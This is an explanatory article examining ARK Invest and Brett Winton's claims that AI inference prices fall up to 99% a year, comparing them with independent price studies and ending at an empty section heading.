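# Brett Winton and ARK Invest on the falling cost of AI inference

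## Who Winton and ARK are, and how they forecast from falling costs

Brett Winton is the chief futurist of ARK Invest, an American fund manager run by Cathie Wood. The firm buys shares in companies working on what it calls disruptive innovation. In much of its research, it argues that a technology is getting cheaper so fast that far more people will use it than most forecasters expect. ARK now applies this argument to AI inference, the process of running a trained model to produce an answer. Its analysts say the cost of inference is collapsing, and they expect this to spread AI through business, make AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps) affordable, and more than double the world's rate of economic growth.

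### The firm and its stake

Winton earned a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT, worked with Wood at the asset manager AllianceBernstein, and joined ARK in February 2014, according to the author's note in his ARK white paper *Disruptive Innovation* (2019). He was director of research when ARK made him its first chief futurist in September 2022. The firm's funds were struggling at the time (Fortune, 2022). His new role covered the "convergence" of five fields: AI, robotics, energy storage, blockchains and the life sciences.

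ARK publishes its forecasts each year as *Big Ideas*. For the 2026 edition, Winton presented the case for economic growth in ARK Invest's recorded talk *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, while his colleagues Frank Downing and Jozef Soja presented the claims about inference prices and agents. The 2026 claims should therefore not all be attributed to Winton, though the method behind them is largely one he has argued for since 2019.

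The research also has a commercial purpose. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas* (2026) summary describes a companion report that "specifies where we believe the investment opportunities live". ARK Invest (2026) ends a July post on robots with a notice that it "may hold a financial interest" in the companies it discusses, and that its forecasts reflect its "inherent bias toward positive expected results". The software company Palantir is one example of such an interest. Soja's May 2026 post on AI agents presents it as a leader in the field, and ARK Invest discusses its share price in its commentary to fund investors for the second quarter of 2026. Winton also works with Wood on the ARK Venture Fund, which, according to NBC Chicago's *This is a unique time*, gives investors access to private technology companies. In its update for the last quarter of 2025, ARK Invest listed SpaceX and the AI developer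 xAI among that fund's top contributors.

The bias matters more for forecasts than for charts of past prices, which anyone can check. In a forecast, ARK chooses the trend, its starting point and how far to extend it.

### Tokens, costs and prices

Training a model is a large expense that a developer pays mostly before the first sale. Inference costs money every time a user asks a question, so its cost largely determines whether a given use of AI is worth paying for. Providers bill for inference by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They list prices in dollars per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the user sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). Analysts often combine the two into a blended price, commonly using three input tokens for every output token. A model priced at $2 for input and $10 for output has a blended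 price of $4.

A provider's cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and staff to produce tokens, while its price is what it charges for them. The price can fall because the cost fell, because a competitor forced the provider to accept a thinner margin, or because the provider chose to sell at a loss to win customers. A provider can also halve its cost and keep the difference. Downing wrote about costs in the January 2025 issue of ARK's newsletter, which leads with Korus's *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright’s Law’s Cost Curve* (2025). He attributed about half of the decline in costs to better hardware and half to software, and predicted that competition would lead providers to pass much of the gain on to users through lower prices. Soja's 2026 post uses "cost" and "price" interchangeably. Outsiders can see providers' prices but mostly have to guess at their costs.

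Even with prices alone, people who argue about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different quantities. The price at fixed capability is the lowest price, on a given date, of any model that reaches a set score on a benchmark. The frontier price is the price of the most capable models on sale on that date. The cost per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it takes to finish a job. An invented example shows how far they can part within a year:

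| | Start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model scoring 50 on a benchmark, per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Most capable model on sale, per million tokens | $10 (scores 50) | $10 (scores 70) |
| Tokens the most capable model uses on one task | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per task with the most capable model | $0.20 | $0.60 |

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by 90%, while the price per token of frontier models has not changed. A buyer who always wants the best model now pays three times as much per task, because the new model works through more steps before it finishes. If last year's quality is enough, a cheaper model that still needs 20,000 tokens does the task for two cents. Soja described the same pattern for ARK, writing that frontier prices had stayed roughly flat while the price of year-old capability had in many cases dropped by more than 90%.

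### How to read a rate of decline

ARK, like most people who track AI prices, states its declines as annual rates. If a price goes from P0 to P1 over t years, the annualized decline is

1 − (P1/P0)^(1/t).

Downing's figures for training are consistent with the formula. He gave the decline as both 75% a year and a halving every six months. With P1/P0 at one half and t at 0.5, the formula gives 1 − (1/2)², or 75%.

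The differences between these rates are clearer as multiples, which are found by dividing 1 by the fraction of the price that is left. A decline of 80% a year is a 5-fold fall, 90% is 10-fold, 95% is 20-fold and 99% is 100-fold. From the same starting price, a 99% annual decline leaves a tenth of the price that a 90% decline does after one year, and a hundredth after two.

The formula uses only two prices, so the choice of dates strongly affects the result. A price that halves in three months and then stays flat has fallen by 50% over the year, but annualizing the first three months gives a 94% decline. Extending a rate forward is also risky because the rate may not hold. In the same newsletter, Downing noted that OpenAI's o3 model needed thousands of dollars of computing to solve one visual puzzle that a person can do in minutes, and wrote that at a 90% annual decline such costs "should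 drop to pennies". That rate would have to hold for about five years, since the price would fall tenfold each year and going from $1,000 to one cent takes five tenfold falls.

### Wright's Law

An annual rate describes a trend without explaining it. ARK's explanation, for technology in general, is Wright's Law. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, found in the early aircraft industry that each doubling of the total number of planes built cut the cost of a plane by about the same percentage. In ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* the firm writes it as

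Y = aX^b,

where X is the number of units produced so far, Y is the average cost per unit, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies Y by 2^b, whatever the starting point. Wood has told a podcast from ICE, the exchange operator, that ARK's investment strategy focuses on technologies that follow this law.

Satellite bandwidth is one of ARK's showcase examples, and SpaceX is one of its holdings. Korus put the cost decline at about 45% for every doubling of the capacity in orbit, which makes b about −0.86. Each doubling leaves 55% of the cost, so a tenfold fall takes about 3.9 doublings, or roughly 14 times the cumulative output. Korus also forecast that costs could fall another 40-fold by 2028. At 45% per doubling, that requires about 72 times as much cumulative capacity, so the cost forecast depends on how many satellites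 SpaceX will launch and how large they will be. If costs fall more slowly with each doubling, the same reduction takes far more output. Our World in Data puts the long-run decline for solar panels at 20% per doubling, and at that rate a tenfold fall takes more than 1,200 times the cumulative output.

Winton argued for Wright's Law in a 2019 article, *Moore's Law Isn't Dead: It's Wrong. Long Live Wright's Law*, which ARK's later publications cite. Moore's Law, in its popular form, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years and the cost of computing falls to match. Winton objected that this relies on a hidden assumption about demand, because costs fall on schedule only while production grows fast enough. He argued that when growth in transistor output slowed, the price decline flattened too. In *Wright's Law*, an ARK podcast episode about the article, he extended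 the idea to electric vehicles and genome sequencing. Batteries later became ARK's favourite precedent. Marjanovic and Korus (2024) write in *Long-Read Sequencing And Single-Cell Genomics Are Shedding Important Light On Neuropsychiatric Disorders* that lithium-ion prices had levelled off until electric cars, each with more battery storage than thousands of smartphones, restarted the doublings in production.

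On past data, Wright's Law forecasts only slightly better than Moore's Law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies. Wright's forecast best, but Moore's was close behind because production tends to grow exponentially, and the two laws then give nearly the same answer. It is also unclear how much of the fall in costs is caused by production, since falling prices also raise production. RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law, part 1* cites a study of wartime manufacturing in the 1940s, when governments placed orders regardless of price. That study attributed only about half of the cost declines to cumulative production.

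A chart of AI token prices against calendar dates is a Moore-style chart, however steep the line, because it doesn't measure output. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, points out that a learning curve gives a straight line against time only if cumulative output grows exponentially. If the price at fixed capability falls by 90% in a year, that is consistent with a 45% decline per doubling if cumulative output grew 14-fold, and with a 68% decline per doubling if it grew only 4-fold. The price chart would look the same in both cases, but they imply very different future prices if growth in usage slows.

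The lack of a constant unit also makes Wright's Law hard to apply to inference. Wright counted similar aeroplanes, but the model that supplies tokens of a given quality may change each year, and a software change can cut the cost of all those tokens overnight without anyone having produced more. When ARK Invest modelled the cost of AI hardware with Wright's Law in 2022, it first defined a constant unit of computing, benchmarked to an Nvidia chip from 2014. Annual rates for inference are not based on such a unit, so they are better read as extrapolations of a trend, a practice Winton's article criticised.

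### From cheaper tokens to faster growth

ARK's argument about the economy links four claims: prices fall, uses of AI that were too expensive become worthwhile, usage and total spending rise, and economic growth accelerates. ARK was reasoning this way before the AI boom. In *Big Ideas 2019*, the firm said it looks for "dramatic cost declines, strong price elasticity of demand" and technologies that feed one another. Price elasticity is how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. In the white paper, Winton listed it among the inputs to ARK's models, along with cost declines, market size and rates of adoption. ARK uses these inputs to estimate cash flows, and then uses the cash flows to estimate what companies could be worth.

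The claim about new uses is the easiest to accept. A company that saves five cents each time a model reads an invoice will pay two cents for the reading but not twenty. Downing added the less obvious point that cheaper inference lets a model use far more computing on one question, so it can solve harder problems. This takes more tokens per task, which offsets some of the saving from cheaper inference.

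ARK's analysts apply the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total consumption of it, to AI usage and spending. The paradox is named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Spending, however, rises only if usage grows by a larger factor than price falls. After a tenfold price cut, a fivefold rise in usage halves the total bill, while a 25-fold rise makes it two and a half times as large. Soja claims that usage and spending have both grown. But he also credits part of the growth to better models at steady prices, and customers paying more for a better product are not an example of the paradox.

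Winton himself presents only the last claim, about growth, which is slightly at odds with his earlier work. In 2019 he wrote that transformative technologies often hold growth back at first. Electrification, for example, slowed growth for more than a decade while businesses rebuilt their factories around it. He allowed about seven years for this investment phase and dated the commercial start of neural networks to 2012, which would put the end of the drag around 2019, though he called the timetable intentionally rough. In the 2026 talk, as technology companies spent heavily on data centres, he counted heavy investment as the first of four ways a new technology speeds growth up.

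## ARK's price charts and the rates they claim

In 2023, the figure that ARK promoted for the falling cost of AI was for training. According to podcast notes for ARK Invest's *FYI* on that year's *Big Ideas*, the cost was falling 70% a year. Training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, according to the notes, which works out to a decline of 69% a year. ARK expected the rate to hold through 2030, which would bring the cost of training the same model down to about $30.

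The 2024 edition put the rate at 75%. That revision lowers the $30 to about $7 when compounded over the eight years from 2022 to 2030. ARK's most detailed early evidence on what customers pay is one slide in the same edition.

### The 2024 slide

The chart in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) tracks the prices OpenAI charged software developers for two families of models. ARK calculated that prices fell 86% a year from GPT-3 in November 2021 to GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, and 92% a year from GPT-4-32k in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. The "32k" refers to the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, which was about 32,000 tokens. OpenAI also sold a standard GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window for half the price.

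ARK did not state its ratio of input to output tokens. A blend of three input tokens to one output token, applied to OpenAI's list prices, gives both of ARK's rates. The table is therefore a reconstruction of ARK's calculation. The last row is an addition that shows the result of starting from the cheaper GPT-4.

| Comparison | Blended price per million tokens | Total fall | Time between prices | Annualized decline |
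|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo | $60 to $1.25 | 98% | 718 days | 86% |
| GPT-4-32k to GPT-4 Turbo | $75 to $15 | 80% | 237 days | 92% |
| GPT-4 (8k) to GPT-4 Turbo | $37.50 to $15 | 60% | 237 days | 76% |

Other sources support the list prices. The venture capital firm a16z gives $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 at launch. huijzer.xyz, a personal site, lists output prices of $60 for GPT-4 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives blended prices of $36 and $14 for the same models, assuming 80% input and 20% output tokens. The output and blended prices together imply input prices of $30 for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo. The 32k version of GPT-4 cost twice as much as the standard version, at $60 for input and $120 for output. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1 for input and $2 for output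 from November 2023.

The exact blend is less certain, because an 80/20 mix also rounds to 86% and 92%. Some input-heavy blend is the most likely explanation, since input prices alone give 88% and 94%, and output prices alone give 82% and 88%.

In the first two rows of the table, GPT-3's price fell by 98% over almost two years, while GPT-4's fell by 80%. GPT-4 has the higher annual rate, 92%, because ARK measured its fall over less than eight months. To fall by 92% over a full year, the blended price had to drop from $15 to about $6.30 by mid-March 2024. OpenAI didn't release a cheaper flagship until GPT-4o in May 2024, so after twelve months the fall from GPT-4-32k was still 80%.

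The baseline matters about as much. ARK had a reason to choose the 32k version of GPT-4, since GPT-4 Turbo had a 128,000-token window and the 32k model was its nearest predecessor. A law firm feeding in long contracts did see its price fall by 80%, or 92% annualized, which is a 12-fold fall per year. But a customer sending short prompts had been paying for the 8k version and saw a fall of 60%, or 76% annualized, which is about 4-fold per year.

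The DeepLearning.AI letter covers a longer period. It tracks the price of OpenAI's flagship model from $36 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $4 for GPT-4o seventeen months later, a decline of about 79% a year. Starting from the 32k version of GPT-4, at $72 in the same blend, gives about 87%. So even with ARK's more expensive starting point, the annual rate of decline was below 92% once another nine months of data were included.

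ARK's text was more cautious than its 92% label. It said that inference costs "seem to be falling at an annual rate of ~86%", the lower of its two rates and the one based on the longer record. It also noted that GPT-4 Turbo produced 44 tokens a second, compared with 12 for GPT-4-32k, an improvement that a price series doesn't measure. ARK also claimed that GPT-4 Turbo cost less than GPT-3 had a year earlier, which is true for most uses. GPT-3 then cost $20 for both input and output, while GPT-4 Turbo's prices of $10 for input and $30 for output average less than $20 when output makes up less than half of the tokens.

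### From 86% to 99%

ARK's claimed rate of decline for inference barely changed over the next year. *AI Just Got 90 to 99.99 Percent Cheaper* (Pooley, 2025) quotes an early 2025 comment in which Wood put the recent declines at 75% a year for training and 85–90% for inference. She was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap models had just unsettled investors, and thought it "may be accelerating the pace of change".

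A year later, with the 2026 edition, the headline figure was a 99% drop. In *AI Infrastructure*, a recorded ARK Invest talk, Downing said the cost of reaching "a certain level of intelligence" had fallen by that much over the previous year. He used the index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and combines many benchmark results into one score.

ARK's 2024 slide and its 2026 figure measure different things, so the change from an 86% decline (7-fold) to a 99% decline (100-fold) does not by itself show that prices began falling much faster. The 2024 slide compares each OpenAI model with its successor. The 2026 figure tracks the price of a fixed capability, so the later model can come from any developer and only has to match the old score. Holding the score constant counts all technical progress as a lower price, whereas buyers who move to each new flagship get part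 of that progress as better quality.

The difference can be large even among OpenAI's models. GPT-4's flagship price fell by about 79% a year, as in the letter above. Jaipuria's *The plummeting cost of intelligence* reproduces a chart by the investor Elad Gil for much the same period, in which the price of "GPT-4 equivalent intelligence" fell 240-fold in 18 months, from $180 per million tokens to less than $1, or about 97% a year. The gap comes mostly from the chart's end point, which appears to be GPT-4o mini, a small model that Gil counted as GPT-4's equal. Its input and output prices add up to 75 cents, which matches $180 divided by 240.

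Gil's chart also seems to start from the expensive version of GPT-4, since $180 is the sum of the 32k model's two prices. With the 8k version, the starting price would have been $90 and the total fall 120-fold. The annual decline would change only from 97% to 96%, but expressed as a multiple it would drop from about 39-fold to about 24-fold a year. Once declines pass 90%, a single percentage point can mean a very large difference in price, and this affects all of ARK's 2026 figures.

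Some of the acceleration since 2024 may well be real, but ARK's two numbers cannot establish it because they use a different measure for each period.

### Several rates from the same year

The 99% is one of several rates ARK gave for 2025. In the companion talk, ARK Invest's *AI Productivity*, Soja said that performance equal to the frontier of a year earlier was now over 90% cheaper "in most cases". He also said that models scoring at least 50% on many benchmarks, including tests of coding, science and following instructions, often cost 1% to 10% of the early-2025 price. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* reports an average decline of 95% for models above the same 50% mark. tmfnk's summary, *ARK Invest Big Ideas 2026*, reports that the price for software development alone fell 91% between April and December 2025, from $3.50 to $0.32 per million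 tokens.

These numbers are compatible. Paying 1% to 10% of the old price means a decline of 90% to 99%. The 95% average falls inside that range, with software development near the slow end and Downing's 99% at the fast end. Downing said that ARK saw the same thing "across many different benchmarks", but Soja's range supports this only for the direction of the trend. On most of the benchmarks Soja described, the price fell by less than 99%, and at the slow end it fell 10-fold rather than 100-fold.

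The spread arises because the price at a fixed capability depends heavily on which models score just above and just below the chosen level. In an invented example, one model scores 41 in December 2024 and costs $25 per million tokens, while another scores 39 and costs $4. A year later, a new model scores 42 and costs 25 cents. The price of reaching a score of 40 has fallen by 99%, from $25 to 25 cents, while the price of reaching 38 has fallen by 94%, from $4 to 25 cents. Lowering the chosen score by two points changes a 100-fold fall into a 16-fold one for the same models and prices.

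A comparison that starts at the end of 2024 is especially likely to show a large price drop. OpenAI had begun selling o1 at $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o had launched at $15. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Any score that required o1 or a similar model was therefore very expensive to reach at the start of 2025, and several developers released cheap reasoning models within months. ARK did not say in the talk which level of the index fell by 99%, so it is unclear whether this explains the drop in its chart.

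Artificial Analysis, which produces the data, also gives a wide range. One of its co-founders said in a talk, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls 10- to 100-fold within six to eighteen months. A 10-fold fall in eighteen months equals an annual fall of 78%, a 100-fold fall in eighteen months equals 95%, and a 100-fold fall in six months equals 99.99%. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that rates differ widely between benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis says with little qualification that costs are falling. Its review of 2025 refers to "the cost of every level of intelligence continuing to fall consistently" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

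ARK also treated time differently in its 2026 figures. The 91% for software development is the actual fall over about eight months. It would be about 97% if ARK had annualized it, as it did with GPT-4 in 2024. The 92% from 2024 is an 80% fall converted to an annual rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the 91% from 2026. The newer figure is more conservative in this respect because ARK did not annualize it.

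Averaging percentage declines can also mislead. Declines of 91% and 99% average 95%, which suggests a typical 20-fold fall, but the actual falls are 11-fold and 100-fold. ForkLog does not report how ARK calculated its average or how far the individual benchmarks were from it. Soja's "over 90% in most cases" is the best short description of ARK's evidence. That is still a large decline, since it means a buyer content with last year's quality usually pays less than a tenth of last year's price.

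The 99% figure spread more widely than Soja's version, eventually without its qualification. According to tmfnk's summary, the report said that costs had fallen by more than 99% "by some measures". Lloyds Bank's *Five charts showing why AI is here to stay*, written for the bank's investment customers, kept the qualification as "some measures suggest". Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who had just interviewed Wood about the report, dropped it, writing in Metatrends' *Big Ideas 2026* that "inference costs have fallen 99% in the last year" and that "software costs dropped 91%". The second statement is also broader than ARK's, whose 91% applies to the tokens of models that are good enough at programming. Those tokens are only part of the cost of producing software.

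### What happened to the best models

These rates all apply to capability that was new a year earlier. ARK said the newest models had not become cheaper in the same way. Soja said in his talk that the price "for the best of the best" had been fairly stable. In his May 2026 post, which draws on Artificial Analysis data from 17 December 2025, he called it "relatively flat".

ARK's investment case depends on this distinction. If all AI models were becoming 99% cheaper every year, it would be hard for their developers, or the software companies building on them, to keep their revenue. Soja responded in ARK's post that this objection "conflates two different markets". Prices for models six to twelve months old were dropping to single-digit cents per million tokens, Soja wrote, while businesses were increasingly willing to pay for the best reasoning available. The answer is reasonable, but it also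 means that the 99% figure doesn't apply to every buyer. A company whose work requires buying the best model each year has seen little of that decline in the price per token.

"Relatively flat" is a loose description for periods longer than a year. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* puts OpenAI's flagship price at $30 per million tokens at first, then $1.25, then about $5 with GPT-5.5 in 2026. These appear to be input prices, since GPT-4 cost $30 for input. The change from $30 to $5 is a decline of about 45% a year over roughly three years, made up of a 24-fold fall followed by a 4-fold rise. Output prices have swung too, and a16z noted that o1 cost as much per output token in late 2024 as GPT-3 had at launch. Frontier model prices can therefore show a steep fall, no change or an increase, depending on the start and end dates.

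## Independent measurements of the price of a given capability

ARK's 2026 figures track the price of a fixed level of capability. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, had already used this method for a16z, and so had Epoch AI in March 2025. This method doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses to finish a task. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, priced benchmark scores the same way for Epoch AI, using newer models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that covers hundreds of models and adjusts for their quality, as economists have long done for computers.

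| Study | What it holds fixed | Period | Counts tokens used? | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | A score of 42 or 83 on one benchmark | 2021 to 2024 | No | 10-fold (90%) |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | The scores of particular older models on six benchmarks | 2021 to early 2025 | No | 9- to 900-fold (89% to 99.9%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The score on each of three benchmarks | April 2024 to November 2025 | Yes | About 5- to 10-fold (80% to 90%) |
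| Roodman and Bye | The score on each of five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | Yes | 13-fold (92%) |
| Zhu | A capability estimate from 64 benchmarks | January 2025 to July 2026 | No | 1.7-fold (40%) |

### The first estimates, from token prices

Appenzeller used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When GPT-3 became generally available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Meta model matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall. GPT-4 was the first model to score 83, in March 2023, and the price of that score fell 62-fold over the next 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. Appenzeller warned that developers can train a model on MMLU itself, by accident or on purpose, which makes a small, cheap model look better than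 it is.

Epoch AI's range of 9- to 900-fold a year is so wide partly because some of its price records were short. The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In Epoch AI's data, that price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents, between May and December 2024. The high annual rate comes from annualizing this seven-month fall, which was traced through only four models. The price of matching GPT-4 on the same questions has a longer record, and Epoch put its decline at 40-fold a year. That rate is the slope of a fitted line, while the first and last prices, $37.50 and 12 cents, give about 27-fold a year. Epoch warned that its fastest declines had all come in the latest year and might not last.

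*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median list price for input, not adjusted for quality, at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under 50 cents by early 2026. But the median can fall when developers release many small models, even if no existing capability gets cheaper.

### The price of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, collected old token prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages and took token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Multiplying the two gave the cost of putting a given model through a given test. They used GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

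log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time.

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with equal scores. A value of −1.67, for example, means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares only about that test would have no reason to choose it. These are the annual falls for the remaining best-value models, with two comparisons:

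| Benchmark | Best-value models (90% interval) | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | 1.6-fold |

The science and mathematics results are solid evidence of a steep decline in price. The software result is much weaker because it is based on 13 price points and its interval includes price increases. This weakness matters because much of ARK's case concerns software.

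Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the decline came from better technology. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so hosting companies compete on the same product and have little room for a markup. The team therefore treated the fall in open-weight prices as a measure of falling costs, and the faster fall in other models' prices as a sign of shrinking profit margins. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year. The team estimated that hardware costs for a given performance were falling by 30% a year, so they multiplied 4.6 by 0.7 to remove that effect. The result, 3.2-fold a year with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8, is their estimate of what they call algorithmic progress. The same calculation for the mathematics benchmark gave 3.3-fold a year.

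The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. The Epoch AI page they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% gain in performance per dollar is only a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would give about 3.5-fold instead of 3.2. The choice of models affects the result far more. When the team included every open-weight model, not just the best-value ones, the GPQA Diamond figure after the hardware adjustment was 0.85, which means no progress. They suggest that many developers were optimizing for speed or other abilities. So the 3-fold rate describes the best deals on the market, and a buyer who doesn't shop around may miss much of the price decline.

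The split between technology and competition matters for forecasts. In an earlier post on the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out that price cuts driven by competition end once prices reach cost, while technical progress could continue. They also found input prices falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so uses where the model writes a lot benefit less.

"Algorithmic progress" here covers nearly everything except chips. The cost of producing a token depends mainly on how many of a model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, are active at once. Developers have cut that number by training small models on the output of large ones (distillation) and by building "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They have also made models of a given size cheaper to run. Appenzeller expected storing parameters in 4 bits instead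 of 16 to improve performance at least fourfold, but was less sure how much further that could go.

Some of the saving on inference is offset by higher training costs. A developer can spend more on training a small model to match a larger one, then pay less each time someone uses it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in inference computing takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training computing. This is worthwhile for a model with millions of users, but the developer still has to recover the training cost.

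### Why ARK's 99% is so much higher

Much of the difference between price declines of 5- to 10-fold a year and ARK's 100-fold comes from the level of capability each side chose. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year (97%) in the highest band and 1.7-fold (41%) in the lowest. ARK's headline figure is for capability that was close to the frontier a year earlier, where prices fall fastest.

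The measured decline also depends on the starting date. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If the slowdown is steady, the price of a newly reached score falls about 37-fold, or 97%, in its first year. ARK's average of 95% for 2025 is therefore believable for recent capability, and 99% is believable for some scores. A buyer should not expect either rate to continue for several years on the same task.

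ARK's charts also leave out the heavier token use of reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues give as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch's from 2025. An example from a dispute about the future of these costs shows that the error can go the other way.

### Ord and Epoch AI on whether the costs persist

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has argued that AI developers are becoming dependent on expensive inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. The argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord thinks it mainly helps models make good use of longer outputs, so users benefit only if they pay for more tokens each time they use the model.

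Ord's numbers come from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model. Using 100 times more computing at inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the same increase in computing raised the score about half as much in reinforcement learning, it would take 10,000 times more computing there to match the gain from 100 times more at inference.

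Epoch AI argues that the cost of any particular task soon falls. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The price per token was nearly 3 times higher for GPT-5.2, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about 3-fold, which is equivalent to about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend "very roughly" at 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

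On training, Epoch replied that Ord had read slopes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that reinforcement learning had probably become more efficient since then. These are fair objections to the 10,000-fold figure, but they don't refute the broader point, much of which Epoch accepts.

Both sides are largely right about cost because they describe different buyers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. The burden Ord describes lasts for a buyer who always wants the best model, even though no single task stays expensive.

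### Did the decline continue through 2026?

The strongest evidence that the price of a given capability has fallen is Roodman and Bye's estimate of 13-fold a year, published in September 2026. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks and found that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games such as chess. But 13-fold is an average going back to 2023, so it doesn't establish what happened in 2026 alone. Their most striking example runs into the summer of 2026. In January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, far above their average.

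In August 2026 Benjamin Dichter reached a similar conclusion from Artificial Analysis data on cost per task. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post for the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, he estimated that the price of a given capability had fallen to about a thirtieth of its level a year earlier, and wrote that the decline was accelerating.

Zhu's index gives a very different result. It compares the listed token prices of models on sale each month, adjusted for capability. The index fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. In the central estimate, all of the decline came in 2025, and the index rose about 5% from January to July 2026, though the interval for those months includes a 17% fall. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so the index drops mainly when good cheap models are released.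 Two months in 2025 account for half of the total change.

Zhu's result differs from Epoch's partly because Zhu averages prices across the market while Roodman and Bye look for the lowest ones, and partly because only their measure includes the fall in tokens per answer. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability, prices still fell only 37% and 57% a year. The levels were the median and the upper quartile for January 2025, so cheap models may already have met them at the start, much as in the lowest band of the MIT study. Zhu also tried to measure cost per task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and didn't show whether the cost rose or fell.

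In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, and left the price of the high-end Sol unchanged. People already using Luna immediately paid a fifth as much for the same usage, but the effect on measured prices depends on the method. In an index that gives equal weight to the roughly 295 listings in Zhu's July data, an 80% cut to one listing lowers the average by about half a percent. In a chart of the cheapest model at each score, the same cut can lower the line 5-fold if Luna was already the cheapest. Roodman and Bye don't say in their newsletter whether their Luna example uses the price before or after the cut. If it uses the price after, the fall without the cut would have been 145-fold instead of 725-fold.

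In mid-2026, the lowest price for reaching a recent benchmark score was probably still falling about 10-fold a year. Prices for older capabilities appear to be falling more slowly, and the price decline across the market as a whole may have paused in the first half of the year. None of these studies supports 99% as a general annual rate of decline.

### What benchmark prices leave out

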